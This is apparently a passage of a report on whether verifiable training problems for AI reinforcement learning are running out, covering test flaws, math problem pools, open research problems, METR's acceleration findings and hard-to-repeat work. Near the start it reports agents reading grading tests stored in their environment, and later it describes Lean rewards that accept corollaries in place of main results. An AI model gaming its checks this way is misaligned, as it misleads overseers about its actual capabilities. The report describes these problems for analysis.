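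The checks also miss some flaws in the tests. Tests written for one repair may require a particular error message or internal function name, so a model that fixes the bug differently fails. Checking the tests with the original repair cannot reveal this problem, because that repair always passes its own tests.

Faults can also make tasks look easier than they are. The grading files are stored in the same simulated computer where the agent works, and Prime Intellect has seen agents exploit this during its training runs. R2E-Gym and Multi-SWE originally left their grading tests where an agent could read them. Prime Intellect now hides such files until the agent has finished, which lowers the risk but does not remove it. If an agent learned to read the tests, the task would appear saturated even though the agent had not learned to repair the software.

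For about two thirds of the search questions, a language model judges whether an answer agrees with the one stored in advance. The model can make mistakes, so these questions are checked less reliably than mathematics problems with numerical answers.

### How many tasks are difficult enough

A task can pass all these checks and still be useless for training. Prime Intellect's checks run without a model, so they do not measure how many tasks are too easy or too hard for a given model.

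In mathematics, the share of uninformative problems can be very large. Only 12.2 percent of Lu and colleagues' pool was informative for gpt-oss-120b. Some developers also drop problems that look impossible, as Bailey and colleagues did with a third of their Lean statements.

Agent tasks are longer and more varied than those mathematics problems, so they may not divide in the same way. The mathematics figures still show how misleading a raw count can be. With batches of 256, one pass through 365,000 tasks would fill about 1,400 batches if every task were informative, but only about 170 if 12.2 percent were.

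Companies that train models on long tasks sometimes use much smaller pools. Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence* reports that the company and NVIDIA built 2,500 verified tasks to train Nemotron 3.5 Super VL on extended office work. That is a third the size of the MATH training set, although a single long task can involve many steps and teach the model more than a short calculation.

Demand for such tasks has created an industry. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of companies that build training environments for AI laboratories, including ones that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. The price of an individual task is harder to establish. The clearest public figure comes from research mathematics, and it is for reviewing problems rather than writing them.

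### Open questions from research papers

Models that have mastered competition problems could move on to research mathematics, which contains problems that no one has solved. Experts have written some research-level problems by hand, but the collections are small and serve mainly as tests. Riemann-Bench has 25 problems, FrontierMath 300 and Soohak 439.

Son, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *RESEARCHMATH-14K*, built a larger set from questions that mathematicians had already published. They gathered 1,233 documents, including papers about open problems, web pages, and lists of questions from workshops and conferences. Two AI agents then processed them:

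1. An agent running GPT-5.5 read each document, copied out the open problems and made a first attempt at rewriting them. It found an average of 17 per document.
2. An agent running Claude Opus 4.7 reread the source and added missing definitions and assumptions. It also searched up to ten later papers for background and for signs that someone had since solved the problem.

The second step made the statements about four times as long. In a sample of 500, GPT-5.5 judged 94.2 percent of the new versions understandable on their own, compared with 67.2 percent of the first versions. The agents produced 20,835 problems. Mathematicians often repeat the same question in different lists, so Son and colleagues removed near duplicates, which left 14,056.

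Of these, 59 percent appeared to be open, 15 percent partly solved and 8 percent solved. The agents could not establish the status of the rest.

Four doctoral students in mathematics checked the wording of some of the problems. In 115 of their 138 reviews, they gave the top rating on all five measures, which included clear notation, complete assumptions and a clear goal. In only five reviews did they report a specific defect that could mislead a specialist or prevent one from working on the problem. But the students picked problems they felt familiar with, and the reviews amounted to about 1 percent of the collection. The results could be worse in fields the students did not know.

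Son and colleagues paid $26 per review, or $3,588 in total. Reviewing the entire collection at that rate would cost about $365,000 and would not produce any answers. Writing and solving a new problem would take an expert much longer than reading one, so a finished task probably costs far more.

### Problems without an answer key

The main obstacle to using unsolved questions in a self-training loop is that a program has no known answer to compare with the model's. If the model produces a proof in ordinary language, someone has to read it to check it.

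Son and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model attempt the problems, then used two stronger models to grade 1,000 of the attempts. Claude Fable 5.1 rated 4.3 percent correct and GPT-5.6-Sol rated 3.7 percent correct. They agreed less on the failures, with Claude Fable 5.1 rating 65.5 percent incorrect and GPT-5.6-Sol 84.2 percent. The difference came from attempts that one judge rated partly right or impossible to verify, so a training reward would depend considerably on the choice of judge.

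They trained three other families of models on these attempts anyway. They removed responses that made no real attempt or cited invented papers, but did not filter for correctness. Scores on graduate- and research-level mathematics rose by an average of 2.1 points, while training on two existing collections of solutions changed them by 0.0 and −0.5 points.

So a model can learn something from mostly unsuccessful work on hard problems. Son and colleagues suggest that the advanced content and the variety of reasoning may explain the improvement. But the models were imitating other models' attempts, so the experiment does not show that a model could keep improving by training on its own unchecked attempts, which R-Zero eventually failed to do.

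Formal statements need no answer key, and Google DeepMind has started translating published research into Lean. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* describes a project that covers thousands of papers and still requires people to review the results. Like the theorems in Mathlib, published theorems already have proofs, so their formal statements should be provable if the translations are right.

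### A run on 4,000 open problems

A strong model can work through open problems quickly. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results from an unreleased model. The model had received about 4,000 problems, and the results filled 722 papers in 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI therefore had something to publish on about 9 percent of the problems.

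Some of the 372 results solve a problem, and others make substantial progress on one. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all came from one agent working from one prompt. ResearchMath-14K contains about 8,300 problems marked as open, and the model was given nearly half that number in a single project.

OpenAI released these as research results. They show how quickly a stronger model can change which problems count as hard, since a single attempt was enough for a model to answer questions that mathematicians had left open. The release is not evidence that anyone trained on the problems.

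It is less clear how many of the remaining problems the model could solve with more attempts. Suppose it made one attempt at each problem. It might have been certain to solve 372 and unable to solve any of the others, in which case a second attempt would add nothing. Or it might have had a 9.3 percent chance on every problem, in which case a second attempt at the 3,628 failures would solve about 337 more. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, but we can't tell where from the number of successes alone.

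An open problem can still be used for training after it is solved. A correct proof supplies the ground truth that the problem lacked, and a weaker model could still learn from trying to find the proof. However, each success leaves fewer problems that the strongest model cannot solve.

Checking the answers was the slower part for many of the papers. About 45 percent came with some code for the proof checker Lean, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Mathematicians have to find mistakes in the papers without Lean code by reading them, and OpenAI withdrew three such papers because of a sign error.

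Lean code also has to state the right theorem. According to the same blog post, as quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mathstodon, about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code lacked a formal statement of the paper's main result. OpenAI had not promised one. For example, one paper settles Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from later in the paper.

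A training loop that rewarded any file accepted by Lean would have counted these 38 as full successes. To prevent that, developers have to finalize the formal statement before the model starts, which requires a correct translation of every open problem. AlphaProof's translator often got Olympiad problems wrong, and research problems may be even harder to translate because they use more specialized definitions.

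### Faster progress at Anthropic

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that hard checkable problems are not running out across the field. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), the independent evaluator METR reported on a study it had carried out inside the company. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. If hard checkable problems were running out, the strongest laboratories should have trouble improving their models on that kind of task.

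The size of the acceleration is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included, but all of these figures are above the earlier pace. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR also reported no diminishing returns strong enough to prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this.

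This counts against the idea that a shortage of problems had already halted progress at Anthropic, but it does not show that problems were plentiful. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes overall capability as the product of training compute and improvements in how efficiently developers use it. Better pretraining, algorithms and training problems can all raise the same benchmark score.

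A shortage of new problems could go unnoticed. Suppose a laboratory's models gain 10 points a year on an index, 5 from pretraining and 5 from reinforcement learning on checkable problems. A few years later, pretraining adds 17 points a year and reinforcement learning only 3. The total yearly gain has doubled, even though the problem pool's contribution has fallen by 40 percent.

Pretraining changes what a model can learn from the same pool, so its contribution is hard to separate from the pool's. A better pretrained model may solve some problems that its predecessor never solved, which makes them informative. It may also solve more of the pool reliably from the start, leaving less to learn from those problems. The overall supply of useful problems could therefore grow or shrink.

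METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Compute was still growing, so it contributed to the progress even if it did not cause the change in pace. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, with other factors probably playing a larger role in late 2025. That assistance could include help with building new tasks. If it relieved a shortage of tasks in this way, the acceleration does not show that there was never a shortage. Models can already write training environments, though many of these environments need repair or removal.

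METR had access to data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute used for each, which might help separate the causes. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

The timing may instead reflect large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, which reached Anthropic later than OpenAI. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, raises this possibility about METR's results. It points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, while Anthropic's had no such speed-up until late 2025.

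If so, the acceleration would be stronger evidence against exhaustion than it is on METR's account, because training on checkable tasks would have caused much of the gain. But the 2024 acceleration is also hard to attribute to one cause. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that within the same few months developers began using more reinforcement learning, more compute when answering questions, and longer written reasoning. The acceleration appeared in three of Epoch's four measures.

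METR's finding also covers only one laboratory. A company with many engineers and capable internal models can build tasks that smaller developers cannot. Public pools could therefore have few hard problems left for strong models while a large laboratory keeps adding new ones to its own pool.

### Work that cannot be repeated

Progress on well-specified tasks may be weak evidence of progress on the rest of what people do. In June 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a task has to be not only checkable but "grindable", meaning that a model can make many attempts at it in parallel, each from the same starting point.

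In computer use, for example, a program can easily check whether an agent ordered the right item from an online shop, but a thousand agents cannot repeatedly use the same checkout, because the shop will detect and block them. Developers can build a copy of the website for agents to practise on. In mid-2026, Patel considered this slow and labour-intensive, and thought it helped explain why models had improved less at using computers than at programming or mathematics. Patel expected this obstacle to shrink because models that are good enough at programming could build the copies themselves.

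Other work has no obvious copy that can be run repeatedly. Elections, court cases and new businesses have clear results, but each attempt takes months or years and changes the conditions for the next. Nobody can rerun the same election a thousand times to find out which decision won it. Hall makes a similar point about ordinary work, where the goal often changes while someone is pursuing it and the same conditions never quite return.

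On this view, the pool of checkable problems covers only a small part of useful work, whether or not it is running out. Training on another million programming tasks would help a model with an election campaign only if the skills transferred. Patel describes the laboratories as betting that they will. After practising on millions of tasks in thousands of environments, a model might become good enough at planning and recovering from mistakes to handle work it has never trained on.

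Patel treats this as an open question but doubts that the transfer is strong enough. Patel's main evidence is a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models can perform worse on texts longer than those they trained on. This is weak support, as Patel partly acknowledges, because trouble with long texts may have little to do with whether planning skills carry over. Experiments with generated environments, such as those by Xiang and colleagues, test transfer more directly, with mixed results.

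Patel moved to shorter timelines for AI progress in November 2026, but real events are hard to repeat under any forecast. In June, Patel proposed instead letting models learn from the work they do for users. A model might spend a week on a project and receive a single verdict from the user at the end. If the verdict was good, developers would train the underlying model to match the predictions of the copy that did the project, which has the whole week's work in its context.

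That method would not need a verifier for each step or a thousand attempts at the same task, so a finite pool of problems would matter much less. It would also lose the protection of ground truth. A user can be satisfied with incorrect work, and any error the user missed would pass into the next version of the model.
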